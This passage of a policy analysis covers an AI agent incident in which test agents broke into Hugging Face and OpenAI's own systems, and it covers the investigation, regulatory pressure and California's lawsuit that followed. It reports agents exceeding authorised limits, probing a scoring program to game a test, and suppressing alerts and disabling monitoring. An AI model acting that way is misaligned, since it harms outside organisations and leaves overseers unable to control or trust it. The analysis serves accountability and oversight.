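The evidence also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. After its own investigation, Hugging Face also described them as looking for answers, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of them already had the answers but wrongly believed that the program would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding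 the answers better would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices during three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had originally agreed to two days. At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but on the last visit OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, some of which they had already seen. Ajeya Cotra told The New York Times that the team understood some major points, including how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have been much less reliable.

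OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent another attack. They also could not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks this later intrusion is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

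The investigators could not run tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they could say whether it had removed anything important that the report did not otherwise mention. They concluded that it had not.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that these AI assistants tended to believe the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators caught several errors and expected that others remained.

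The investigators estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the activity on the agents' main communication channel. They found no case of an agent successfully altering a record after the event, but they could not rule this out, particularly after 13 July. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

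As usual for METR, the investigators took no payment, but they had about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but it also confirms that depending on a developer for access can influence an assessor.

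METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to Reuters, developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

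### What OpenAI did by choice and under pressure

No court or regulator ordered OpenAI's most expensive steps. By 26 August it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had also moved staff to safety and security work. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

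OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful, since another attack could have damaged its reputation and its own systems. It also attributes some of the changes to the growing capabilities of its Astra models, so it might have made those changes even without the attack. The pauses still show that a developer will sometimes accept a substantial delay without a specific penalty forcing it to.

Outside pressure grew at the same time. In August the attorneys general of several states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) puts the coalition at 15 states and says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. If OpenAI's account is correct, that claim is wrong, and the states were threatening consequences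 before they had the basic facts right.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

On 16 September OpenAI published a policy on disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The policy is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses, because several states and a senator were already asking questions.

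### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, in the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

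Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, and press reports do not list that law among the lawsuit's grounds. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a state can use a breach of another law to support a claim under it.

The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks and whether a developer follows its own framework. To prove deception under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with what the company did, without having to show that anyone risked a catastrophe.

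Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

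The court could count violations very differently. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and the penalties came to about $302 million. OpenAI could face a similarly large number of violations if the court counted each misleading statement that reached a customer. The court orders could matter more than the penalties, because they could affect how OpenAI tests every future model.

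The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others were not necessarily attacks of similar size. A loss of control could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to one taking over a server. The figure is also little help in estimating how often such incidents happen unless OpenAI reveals how many tests it ran.

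Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson describes the alleged withholding as obstruction, but it is not a separate claim in the lawsuit. The accusation is also hard for the public to judge without seeing the full exchange between the two sides.

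OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure policy, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

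Other developers have reported similar incidents, and Bonta has said he is examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But this does not answer the claim that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, or explain why it resumed testing after the warnings in June and July. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

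Much of the case relies on facts that OpenAI disclosed, such as its report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. This may strengthen other developers' fear that honesty will be punished.

### Which lever was weakest

OpenAI and California agree on many of the events but explain them differently. Which lever failed depends on why OpenAI continued the tests.

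| | OpenAI's account | California's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why the tests continued | Some staff saw warning signs, but the leaders responding in July did not understand their significance | The company put growth and fast development ahead of safety |
| Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack? | Agents used previously unknown flaws in a test environment that OpenAI had checked, though it missed some signals | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
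| Weakest lever | Standards for monitoring tests and stopping them | Incentives to put safety before speed |
| Most useful remedy | Clear rules on when to stop a test and who decides | Penalties and court orders that make unsafe testing costly |

The public evidence points most strongly to standards. OpenAI had monitoring technology and staff who had seen agents break the rules, but its procedures let a test continue after an alert. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI later adopted would have given the people on call on 27 June much clearer guidance on when to stop the test, which a larger fine would not have done.

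California could reply that OpenAI would have written such a rule earlier if it had expected to pay heavily for an accident. This is plausible, and internal messages could help settle it. If they show that managers knew about the danger and continued the tests to save time, incentives were the main problem. If the warnings never reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests, OpenAI's explanation is stronger. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover these decisions, but Bonta may be able to obtain the messages through the lawsuit.

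On either account, outsiders had weak evidence. The public learned about the attack because the agents harmed another company that noticed and spoke up, and it still knows much less about the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". One attack discovered this way cannot show how common such failures are, or whether developers with stricter rules have fewer of them. To find out, researchers would need comparable records from several developers, including the number of tests each ran and the incidents that harmed nobody outside the developer.
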